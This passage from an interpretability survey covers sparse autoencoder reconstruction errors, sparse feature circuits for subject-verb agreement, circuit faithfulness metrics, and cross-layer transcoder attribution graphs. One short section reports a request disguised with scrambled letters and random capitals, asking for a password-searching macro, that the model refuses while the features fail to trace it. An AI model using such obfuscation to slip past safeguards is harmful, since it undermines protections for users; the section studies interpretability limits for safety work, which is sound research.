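The matrix B and the vector c are the same for every token. A linear map might predict the error if the SAE is missing a feature. If the SAE has no feature for some direction, and that direction is perpendicular to all the others, the error along it is the activation's component in that direction, which is a linear function of x. If the SAE instead has the feature but sets it to zero whenever its activation is below 1, the error is the whole component below 1 and zero above it, which is not a linear function.

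Engels and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The regression for the error vector explained 15 to 72% of the variance, depending on the SAE. A separate regression explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Shrinkage accounts for little of the predictable part of the error vector. If the first regression had only restored lost length, its prediction would have pointed the same way as the activation, but the cosine between them was about 0.5.

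Engels and colleagues describe the first result as covering about half of the error vector. Shi and colleagues add that the percentages are averages over coordinates with different variances, so they are not exactly shares of the total error. They also caution that predictable structure may not consist of interpretable features.

The two parts respond differently to a larger dictionary. At the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the linear error shrank as the number of features grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as long as L0 did. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token, the fitted curve for the total error is

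FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of features. The linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in an SAE with 16,000 features. If one takes half of the fitted error at that size as the constant nonlinear part, a rough calculation gives the following:

| Features | Total FVU | Linear part | Nonlinear part | Nonlinear share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 50% |
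| 131,000 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 62% |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 71% |
| No limit | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 84% |

Adding features shrinks only part of the error, and halving that part takes about nine times as many features. The total error levels off at 0.19, close to the one-fifth of the variance that Gao and colleagues' fit leaves unexplained in GPT-4.

The same pattern appears for individual tokens. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly, and on those tokens the linear error falls as SAE size increases while the nonlinear error hardly changes.

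### Where the constant part comes from

Engels and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder that a sparse dictionary can't represent. The SAE's error then comes from features it has not learned, the dense remainder, and mistakes it introduces in the features it has learned. They suggest that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and the dense remainder, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced mistakes.

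GPT-2 small's position embedding, which encodes where a token is in the text, may be an example of dense structure. Gurnee notes that it occupies about 20 dimensions, so an SAE would need around 20 active features just to reproduce the position accurately.

To test their account, Engels and colleagues fed an SAE its own reconstructions, for which they knew every feature. They added noise either to the input, to imitate a dense remainder, or to the output, to imitate mistakes the SAE introduces. The estimates of the two sources correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the matching noise, and at no more than 0.14 with the other kind. However, the method failed on sums of random vectors, even without added noise, so it depends on real features being arranged like those of the SAE.

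The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differed only modestly. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. The features of the SAE trained on the nonlinear error also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These results are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer unlearned features, but they are far from showing that it contains none.

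Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error harm predictions. Engels and colleagues added each part separately back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the increase in cross-entropy loss this removed. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect for the linear part. The nonlinear error therefore affects later layers, even if the SAE created much of it.

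Engels and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search for a better set of active features for each activation. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part of the error almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier components predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. This may help explain some error nodes in a circuit, but most of their content remains unknown.

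If the nonlinear error stays constant at a given sparsity, adding features can't remove it, and it makes up a growing share of the remaining error. This extrapolates from existing dictionaries, though. At other layers the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. It also fell when more features were active per token, but that makes the description less sparse and the graphs therefore larger. As Shi and colleagues stress in their 2026 survey, a constant in a fitted curve doesn't prove that every method must leave the same error, and nobody has derived the constant from the theory of how networks pack features together.

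### What has followed since 2024

Training SAEs on narrower data seems to reduce the linear part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope's general SAEs with SAEs trained only on clinical text, using Gemma-2-9B for both. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable, so the general SAEs had evidently missed structure that a sparse dictionary could have represented. The specialised SAEs did not solve the harder part of the problem, which is the nonlinear error.

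Some of the error comes from the training objective rather than from anything unusual in the network, and even an optimal dictionary makes it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, including conditions on what it can leave in the residual. The analysis uses the usual SAE loss, with decoder vectors of length 1 and an activity penalty with coefficient 2λ. If an activation has a component of size r along one feature's direction, and no other feature overlaps with that feature, the loss is lowest when the feature's activation is r − λ, or zero if r is below λ. With λ = 1, a component of 0.8 stays entirely in the error, and a component of 3 leaves 1 in the error.

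The Gemma Scope SAEs are trained with a penalty on the number of active features instead. Large components need not shrink under this penalty, but the SAE still omits small ones that improve the reconstruction too little to offset it. This produces the threshold error described above, which is nonlinear and depends more on the strength of the penalty than on the size of the dictionary. It may be one reason why the nonlinear error stays constant at a fixed L0 and falls when L0 rises.

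Dorrell also found that real SAEs satisfy the optimality conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them as data becomes less similar to it. An error node on an unusual prompt may therefore reflect a poor fit between the dictionary and the text as well as missing features.

Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, can recover facts from the error in Gemma-2-2B, such as whether a statement about a city is true. They seemed at first to work better on the error than on the full activation, but that advantage disappeared with a better method of fitting the probes. Probing can show that the error contains information, but not whether later layers use it.

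Interventions provide stronger evidence. Researchers used a subject-verb agreement task to test whether the errors in Gemma-2-2B hold intermediate steps towards features that SAEs capture only in later layers. They replaced the errors at the last token with their averages over many prompts in all but the final two layers, which reduced the model's performance to 0.13, where the intact model scores 1. Restoring the original values of the 25 most important features per layer around layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

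Much of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through features that the dictionaries already contain. The recovery could mean that the errors hold steps in computing those features, or only that later layers fail when they receive an unnatural input. But inserting errors from a prompt with the opposite subject number also pushed the model towards the other verb form, which an unnatural input would not obviously do. At least some of these errors therefore appear to carry information specific to the prompt. Nobody has yet repeated the test with the linear and nonlinear parts separated.

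## Subject-verb agreement circuits, with and without the error terms

Researchers can also use an SAE to split up the original network's activations without replacing any part of the network. They write each activation x as a reconstruction plus an error vector, x = x̂ + ε, where the reconstruction is a sum of features. This leaves the network's computation exactly the same. They can then switch off chosen features or errors and measure how well the network still performs a task.

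In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) identified circuits for subject-verb agreement, the choice between forms such as "has" and "have". They found that fewer than 100 nodes account for most of a small model's performance on this task. But this count includes error nodes, and the circuits do much worse without the error nodes from the residual stream.

### Prompts and nodes

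The small model is Pythia-70M, which has six layers. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of each attention block, the output of each MLP and the residual stream after each layer. In the published version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added Gemma-2-2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and there are four sentence types:

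| Sentence type | Example prompt | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

A node is one feature, or one whole error vector, at one token position. Attention and normalisation run as usual, so a node's effect includes any change it causes in where later heads attend. An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns leaves out these changes.

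### Estimating each node's effect

To choose the nodes of a circuit, Marks and colleagues estimate each node's indirect effect on a score m. Take the prompt "The teacher", paired with "The teachers", and let m be log P(are) − log P(is). The indirect effect of a node a is

IE(a) = m(first prompt, with a set to its value on the paired prompt) − m(first prompt)

A large effect means that the node strongly influences the model's choice between the two verbs. Measuring effects directly takes a separate run of the model for each node, and Pythia-70M's SAEs have several hundred thousand features. The approximation that needs the least compute, attribution patching, multiplies the change in the node's activation by the slope of m at the activation's original value. It estimates the effects of all nodes with two forward passes and one backward pass.

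The slope at one point can give a very poor estimate of a feature's effect. Suppose a singular-noun feature has an activation of 4 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers". Suppose m is −3 when the activation is 3 or more and rises by 1 for each unit below 3. Setting the feature to 0 raises m from −3 to 0, so the true effect is 3. But the slope at 4 is zero, so attribution patching gives an effect of 0.

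Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, which averages the slope over ten evenly spaced points between the two values. Here the points are 0, 0.4, 0.8, up to 3.6. Eight of them lie below 3, so the average slope is −0.8 and the estimated effect is −0.8 × (0 − 4), or 3.2. In Pythia-70M, the estimate that takes less compute was accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

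In the last step, Marks and colleagues average each node's estimate over many prompts and keep the nodes whose average is above a threshold in absolute value. They select edges in a similar way. Raising the threshold gives a smaller circuit.

This procedure evaluates nodes one at a time, so it can miss redundant features. If either of two features is enough to produce the right verb, changing just one has no effect and neither passes the threshold. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* instead learns a mask that switches features on or off together, and finds smaller circuits that explain the model's behaviour better. *CircuitLasso* (2026) fits a linear surrogate over SAE features and then ablates the resulting circuit in the original model. Ablation in the original model can test a circuit chosen by any method, without relying on the approximation used to choose it.

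### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

To score a circuit C, Marks and colleagues run the model with every node outside C set to its average value at that token position. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the average score with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the score of the whole model and m(∅) is the score with every node at its average. Completeness uses the same formula for the rest of the model, with the circuit's own nodes set to their averages. It should be close to 0, since a complete circuit leaves nothing outside it that can do the task.

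In this invented example, m is the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one:

| Nodes left intact | m | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.00 | 1 |
| The circuit | 2.30 | 0.75 |
| Everything except the circuit | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.20 | 0 |

The circuit's faithfulness is (2.30 − 0.20) / (3.00 − 0.20) = 0.75, and its completeness is 0.14 / 2.80 = 0.05. The two scores need not add up to 1. When the circuit contains only one of two relevant parts of the model, both scores will be low if the task needs both parts and high if either part can do the task alone.

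Circuit faithfulness is narrower than the behavioural faithfulness discussed earlier because it covers only one task and one difference between two verbs. It also differs from the graph completeness and replacement scores reported with attribution graphs.

Marks and colleagues score only the later two-thirds of each circuit. The early layers mostly process particular words, and the sentences used to find the circuit contain different words from the test sentences, so the early nodes would not apply to the test sentences. The reported scores therefore apply only when the first third of the model works normally.

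### How much the circuits explain

In Pythia-70M, about 100 feature-circuit nodes account for most of the performance, while it takes about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures are about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Completeness also differs greatly. Ablating a few nodes from a feature circuit removes the model's ability to do the task, while the same effect requires ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

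The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted explain much less. For agreement across a relative clause, they adjusted the threshold to get a circuit that was small enough to label by hand and had a faithfulness above 0.2. The Pythia-70M circuit has 86 nodes and the Gemma-2-2B circuit has 223, and both have a faithfulness of 0.21.

On the invented scale above, a score of 0.21 corresponds to an m of about 0.79, so the circuit alone favours the correct verb by about 2.2 to 1, compared with about 20 to 1 for the whole model. Such a circuit still tends to choose the right verb, but most of the model's preference comes from nodes that nobody has labelled.

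The 86 nodes explain a fifth of the performance on agreement across a relative clause, while 100 nodes explain most of the performance averaged over four sentence types. Some of these types are probably easier to capture than agreement across a relative clause, which may account for the difference.

The labelled circuits suggest a plausible procedure. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and attention then carries the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma-2-2B also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track the number of its main noun. But both circuits include error nodes, which Marks and colleagues could label only by their position in the graph.

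Marks and colleagues also tested whether labelled features are useful in a more practical setting. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learned to rely on gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

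They then found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. The classifier's match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance, and its accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. The labels were good enough to predict what the features do in the original network, even without a full account of how the classifier works.

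### Deleting the error nodes

An error node counts as one node but holds a whole vector, which has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a comparison with single neurons unfair, so they also scored circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest score any circuit could reach, however many features it had.

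The size of the errors does not explain this difference. The following figures are for the Pythia-70M SAEs, with one SAE inserted at a time:

| Where the SAE is | Variance explained | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

The residual-stream SAEs explain at least as much variance as the attention SAEs, but their errors do far more damage. An error in an attention or MLP output affects only one addition to the residual stream, while an error in the stream itself affects the sum of all additions so far.

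*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports the same problem in Gemma-2-2B. As the previous section described, some of the errors in that model seem to carry information about the subject's number.

The error nodes alone are not enough for the task either. Ablating a few features from the circuit removed the model's performance even when all the error nodes were kept. The model needs both the features and the residual-stream errors here, so the circuit's features alone are not a sufficient explanation. Marks and colleagues found that error nodes account for a smaller share of the effect in circuits found with better SAEs, and suggest that this share could be used to measure an SAE's quality.

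*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Pythia-70M experiment on three of the four sentence types, using a different method to estimate effects. Again, about 100 features explained most of the performance, and about 1,500 neurons explained half. Removing the residual-stream errors again did severe damage, and removing the other errors did less. These results make it unlikely that integrated gradients produced the pattern. But the experiment used the same SAEs, so it doesn't show that other dictionaries would give the same result.

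### Raw neurons without any error

Another weakness of the comparison with neurons is that Marks and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of an activation vector, including coordinates of the residual stream and of an MLP's output. The neurons inside an MLP, between its two matrices, are different units. The nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, which creates pressure during training for individual neurons to have distinct roles. This pressure is absent for the output coordinates.

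Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reran the agreement test with these inner neurons on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits of equal quality. With RelP instead, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made the neuron circuits comparable to SAE circuits.

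RelP itself uses a linearised network. It computes slopes through a version of the model in which attention patterns and normalisation denominators are constants, much as in a local replacement model. Llama's activation function multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x, and RelP makes the function linear by holding that factor constant. This linearised model contains no dictionary, so it has no reconstruction error.

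Another rule halves the slope when Llama's MLPs multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if y = x · x and x = 3, the output is 9 and the slope is 6, so multiplying slope by input attributes 18 to x. Halving the slope corrects this to 9.

These approximations can estimate the effects of changing activations much better than the original network's slopes can. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with directly measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching, which uses the original slopes, and 0.956 for RelP, which uses the approximations. Freezing the nonlinear parts removes real dependencies, but in a deep network it also removes a lot of noise from the slopes.

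Arora and colleagues use the linearised network only to select neurons. They score the circuits in the original model, so a poor linear approximation would lead to a bad choice of neurons and a low score. The score therefore directly tests the linearised graph, at least for the choice of nodes.

The result weakens the case that SAEs are needed to find small agreement circuits, and Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Gemma 2 models. But the 200-neuron circuit contains only MLP neurons, so attention runs normally when its faithfulness is measured. When Arora and colleagues also ablated edges, starting from 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges for a faithfulness above 0.8. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

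Features may be easier to interpret than neurons. In a test by Marks and colleagues, people gave features from agreement circuits an average interpretability rating of 62 out of 100, and neurons 30. But those neurons included the mixed coordinates mentioned earlier, so we can infer little from the ratings about the inner neurons that Arora and colleagues used.

### Whether a circuit recurs across prompts and tasks

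A high average score across prompts doesn't show that the model uses the same nodes each time. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, but not agreement. They selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated effects for each prompt, then defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the prompts.

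When the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit with integrated gradients and 78.4% with RelP. These circuits were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than zeroing another task's circuit, but only by 0.7 percentage points with integrated gradients and 5.4 points with RelP.

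Circuits of individual MLP neurons showed the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another task's, but the task circuit covered only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit with integrated gradients and 4.5% with RelP. Li and Subramani also tried circuits made of features and report preliminary evidence that these don't recover consistency and specificity either.

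The two experiments select very different numbers of units, which may explain why the figure for neurons is low even though 200 neurons almost fully explain agreement. The top 10% of neurons in these models is 23,000 to 35,000 per prompt, and most of them probably have small effects whose ranking changes easily. The agreement prompts are also unusually uniform. Sentences of one type have the same structure word for word, so researchers can average effects at each position. A small circuit for such sentences may not describe how the model handles agreement in ordinary text.

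Marks and colleagues' circuits give some evidence that the mechanisms for agreement generalise across grammatical structures. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features in both models. They overlap less with the circuits for the other two sentence types.

Two attribution methods can give similar faithfulness scores, as they did on Pythia-70M, yet identify different parts of a model as important. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits of heads and MLPs found for the same task with integrated gradients and with RelP had an overlap of 0.23, whereas circuits found for two different tasks with integrated gradients had an overlap of 0.56.

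### What replaces an ablated node

All these scores also depend on the value researchers assign to ablated nodes. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 before a plural verb and 3 before a singular one. Setting it to its average of 4 removes information about the subject's number but leaves later layers with the information that a verb should follow. Setting it to zero removes both.

Using average values therefore allows smaller circuits, because a circuit doesn't need to include nodes that do the same thing on every prompt. This works for studying how the model chooses between "has" and "have", but the resulting circuit won't explain why the model predicts a verb at all. Using zero instead is a stricter test, but it can create activations that never occur in normal use, which may cause some of the damage.

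A third option is to give ablated nodes their values from the paired prompt, as in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests for methods that find circuits. This changes the scale, because the model favours the wrong verb when every node takes its value from the paired prompt. In the invented example, m(∅) would be about −3.00 instead of 0.20, and a circuit with an m of 0.79 would score 3.79 / 6.00, or 0.63, instead of 0.21. In practice, the circuit's m would probably fall as well, because the nodes outside it would now push the output towards the wrong verb.

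The main comparisons seem to hold under such changes. Arora and colleagues obtained the same ranking of neurons and other units with zeros as with averages, in a version of the test that finds circuits without paired prompts. Li and Subramani used zeros for their main results and reached the same conclusions with averages. But a faithfulness of 0.21 or 0.75, like the fraction of loss recovered, can be interpreted only alongside the ablation used to compute it.

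## Anthropic's 18-layer model with every MLP replaced

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the output of every MLP in an 18-layer research model with a reconstruction from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). They ran this replacement model without correcting its errors, on prompts where the original model had predicted the next token correctly but without much confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of these prompts.

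### How the cross-layer transcoder works

At layer ℓ, a CLT computes its feature activations from the residual stream x(ℓ) and reconstructs the MLP output as follows:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations at layer ℓ, E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix and D(1→ℓ) is the decoder matrix from layer 1 to layer ℓ. A feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so the CLT has 17 layers and a feature writes to nine of them on average. With the same number of features, the CLT therefore has about nine times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

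Training adjusts all the matrices together to minimise the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers

sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ), summed over features

The vector dᵢ joins all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end, and λ and c are hyperparameters. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the sparsity loss however strong it is. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoder vectors to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

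Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features in total. The largest was trained on about 3 billion tokens and had 88 active features per token, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% averaged over layers. A CLT with 30 million features, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 235 active features per token and a higher error of 21.7%.

### The same top token on half of the prompts

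The test prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books. Ameisen and colleagues sampled them at random from those where the original model's top prediction was correct and had a probability below 80%, to avoid "boring" tokens. Excluding confident predictions makes the test harder, since a small error seldom changes them, but excluding wrong predictions probably makes it easier, because models tend to be less sure when they are wrong. The 50% is therefore not an estimate of agreement on ordinary text, which could be higher.

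Agreement rose with the size of the CLT and was higher than with PLTs that had the same total number of features. That comparison favours CLTs, which have more parameters per feature and take more compute to train. With equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others.

Another baseline used the model's own neurons and set activations below a chosen threshold to zero. With no threshold, the neurons reproduce the model perfectly, but too many are active for a person to interpret. Raising the threshold leaves fewer, more interpretable neurons active but increases the error. Both kinds of transcoder achieved a much better tradeoff between error, sparsity and interpretability.

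*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a similar figure for a public model, GPT-2 small. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, of which 79 were active per token. Its token accuracy was 59%, presumably the share of tokens on which its top prediction matched the original model's.

### Why errors compound

In the full replacement model, each transcoder after the first reads a stream that earlier reconstructions have already altered. For a single PLT, let f be the original MLP, g the transcoder, x the original input and δ the accumulated change in that input. The difference between the two outputs is then

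g(x + δ) − f(x) = [g(x) − f(x)] + [g(x + δ) − g(x)]

The first bracket is the transcoder's error on a normal input, and training reduces only this part. The second is its response to an input that was not in its training data. Both are added to the residual stream, so the next layer starts from a larger δ. Attention also runs normally in this test, so an altered stream can change which tokens the heads attend to.

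If each of 17 layers adds an error of size 1 in the same direction, the total error is 17. If each layer also enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the total is about 40. Real errors point in different directions and partly cancel, but the example shows why the average error per layer is a poor predictor of the final error.

CLTs have some protection against this. A feature at the first CLT layer computes its activation before any error arises, and everything it writes to later layers uses that activation. A PLT has to compute new features at every layer from the altered stream. This may be one reason the CLT agreed with the original more often.

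A local replacement model adds the errors back, so it agrees with the original model on 100% of the prompts, including the half where the features alone would have produced a different token. The scores for attribution graphs therefore measure how much of the computation passes through the error nodes.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues start from the edge weights of the graph. They take the absolute value of each weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

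B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Each path counts as the product of the shares along it.

The same scores can be calculated from a random walk that starts at the output and repeatedly steps back from a node to one of its inputs, choosing each with probability equal to its share of the node's total input. The walk ends when it reaches an input token or an error node, since neither has any inputs. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at an input token, which is the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens through features rather than from errors. The completeness score is the probability that a single step from a node leads to a feature or token, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

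Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature B, B gets 80% from feature A, and A gets 80% from a token, with errors supplying the rest at each step. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, because it counts only influence that can be traced from the output back to the token, and the tracing stops at any error.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone", the graphs scored as follows:

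| Dictionary (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Both graphs explain the inputs of a typical important node almost equally well, so most of the difference in replacement score probably comes from path length. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. If each step keeps the share given by the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. Both are close to the published values, though the calculation is rough because the path lengths come from another prompt. A CLT gets much of its advantage by skipping intermediate steps, which the original network may still perform.

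Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores across their 260 evaluation prompts more than any other change of method. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

### What the scores leave out

Neither score requires running a replacement model, and a better replacement model can score worse. This happened in a joint replication by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce. The researchers took PLTs for GPT-2 with skip connections (an added linear path from each MLP's input to its output) and trained them further to match the original model's predictions with all transcoders inserted at once. KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the unexplained variance hardly changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

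One possible reason is that the score uses absolute values. If one error node adds 5 to a feature and another subtracts 5, the feature's activation doesn't change, but the errors count as 10 units of influence. Training on the final predictions can produce transcoders whose errors cancel, but the score still counts those errors in full.

In the same replication, adding skip connections to per-layer transcoders (PLTs) reduced their reconstruction error at equal sparsity but didn't generally improve their replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is because the linear path carries errors forward from earlier layers.

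Scores are also hard to compare between models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both are well above the values in the table, although these CLTs explain only 70 to 80% of the variance, while the 18-layer model's CLT has an error of 11.5%. The difference in scores may come from the models or the prompts. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they continue to minimise reconstruction error.

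### The cost of pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it. The standard method ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. It then does the same for edges, with a threshold of about 98%. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

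To score a pruned graph, Lindsey and colleagues add the contribution of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and token. The features that pruning removes thus count as unexplained, which they are for anyone who reads only the smaller graph. Ameisen and colleagues give these results for a prompt that asks for an acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA":

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
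|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the input to important nodes comes from errors or from features removed from the graph. The simplified diagrams in publications leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

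Pruning is still a better way to get a small graph than training a very sparse transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the transcoder should have 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph needs, with pruning to remove the rest.

### A disguised request that the features miss

On some prompts there is hardly anything left to prune. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request, written with scrambled letters and random capitals, for a macro that searches files for passwords. The model refuses it. The graph for this prompt contains features related to refusal where the answer begins, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so one can't trace how the model recognised the request as harmful.

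The likely cause is that such text is rare in the CLT's training data. This is a serious limitation for safety work, since people trying to get round a model's safeguards often use unusual text. The problem also extends beyond disguised prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that many of their graphs had too many error nodes for them to trace the important circuits.

### Questions that attention decides

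Neither score reflects failures caused by frozen attention, because both take the attention pattern as given. A graph could therefore have a replacement score of 1 and still omit the step that determines the answer. The repeated "Aunt Sally" was one such case. Ameisen and colleagues found another in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B". The graph attributes this answer to features on the token "B" in the question, but does not show how the model picked that option over the other two.

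Ge and colleagues had already examined attention scores in their transcoder circuits in 2024. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, made this a regular part of attribution graphs. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is

score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where x(q) is the stream at the token that looks for information, x(k) is the stream at the token it may draw on, and W is a fixed matrix. Write each stream vector as a sum of features, a bias and a reconstruction error, and the score becomes a sum over pairs. The pair of feature i at the first token and feature j at the second contributes

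aᵢ aⱼ · (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

where a is a feature's activation and v its decoder vector. With 100 active features at each token, this gives 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens, but often a few large terms are easy to interpret.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded to features on the token "Sally" that mark names in general and features that mark names of aunts and uncles. The aunt-and-uncle features were present because other heads had earlier copied information from "Aunt" to "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the important heads' attention calculation, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead.

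In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. This explanation was tested by moving the feature to another option. It explains why the model chose "B" but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Error nodes again obscured the inputs from the question.

The method also records which heads carry each edge, which can be essential for explaining an answer. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer get much of their input from generic features on the word "banana". But one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set does when it doesn't, a difference that is lost in a graph that adds all heads together.

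These additions explain a head's attention scores before the softmax, but not the final attention pattern. How much the head attends to one token also depends on its scores for all the other tokens, which researchers still have to examine by hand.

### Replacing attention as well

It is difficult to record which heads an edge runs through in a transcoder graph, because it may run through several in turn. If two features are five layers apart and each layer has 10 heads, then at each layer the signal can pass through any one head or bypass them all, which gives 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes. CLTs have the same problem. Kamath and colleagues therefore tried placing features between the layers, so that every edge crosses only one layer of attention.

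One version of the replacement model also covered attention by using multi-token transcoders, whose features move between tokens along weighted combinations of the original heads' attention patterns. Another version kept the transcoders for the MLPs and added SAEs on the attention outputs. In both versions, errors built up in the residual stream across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

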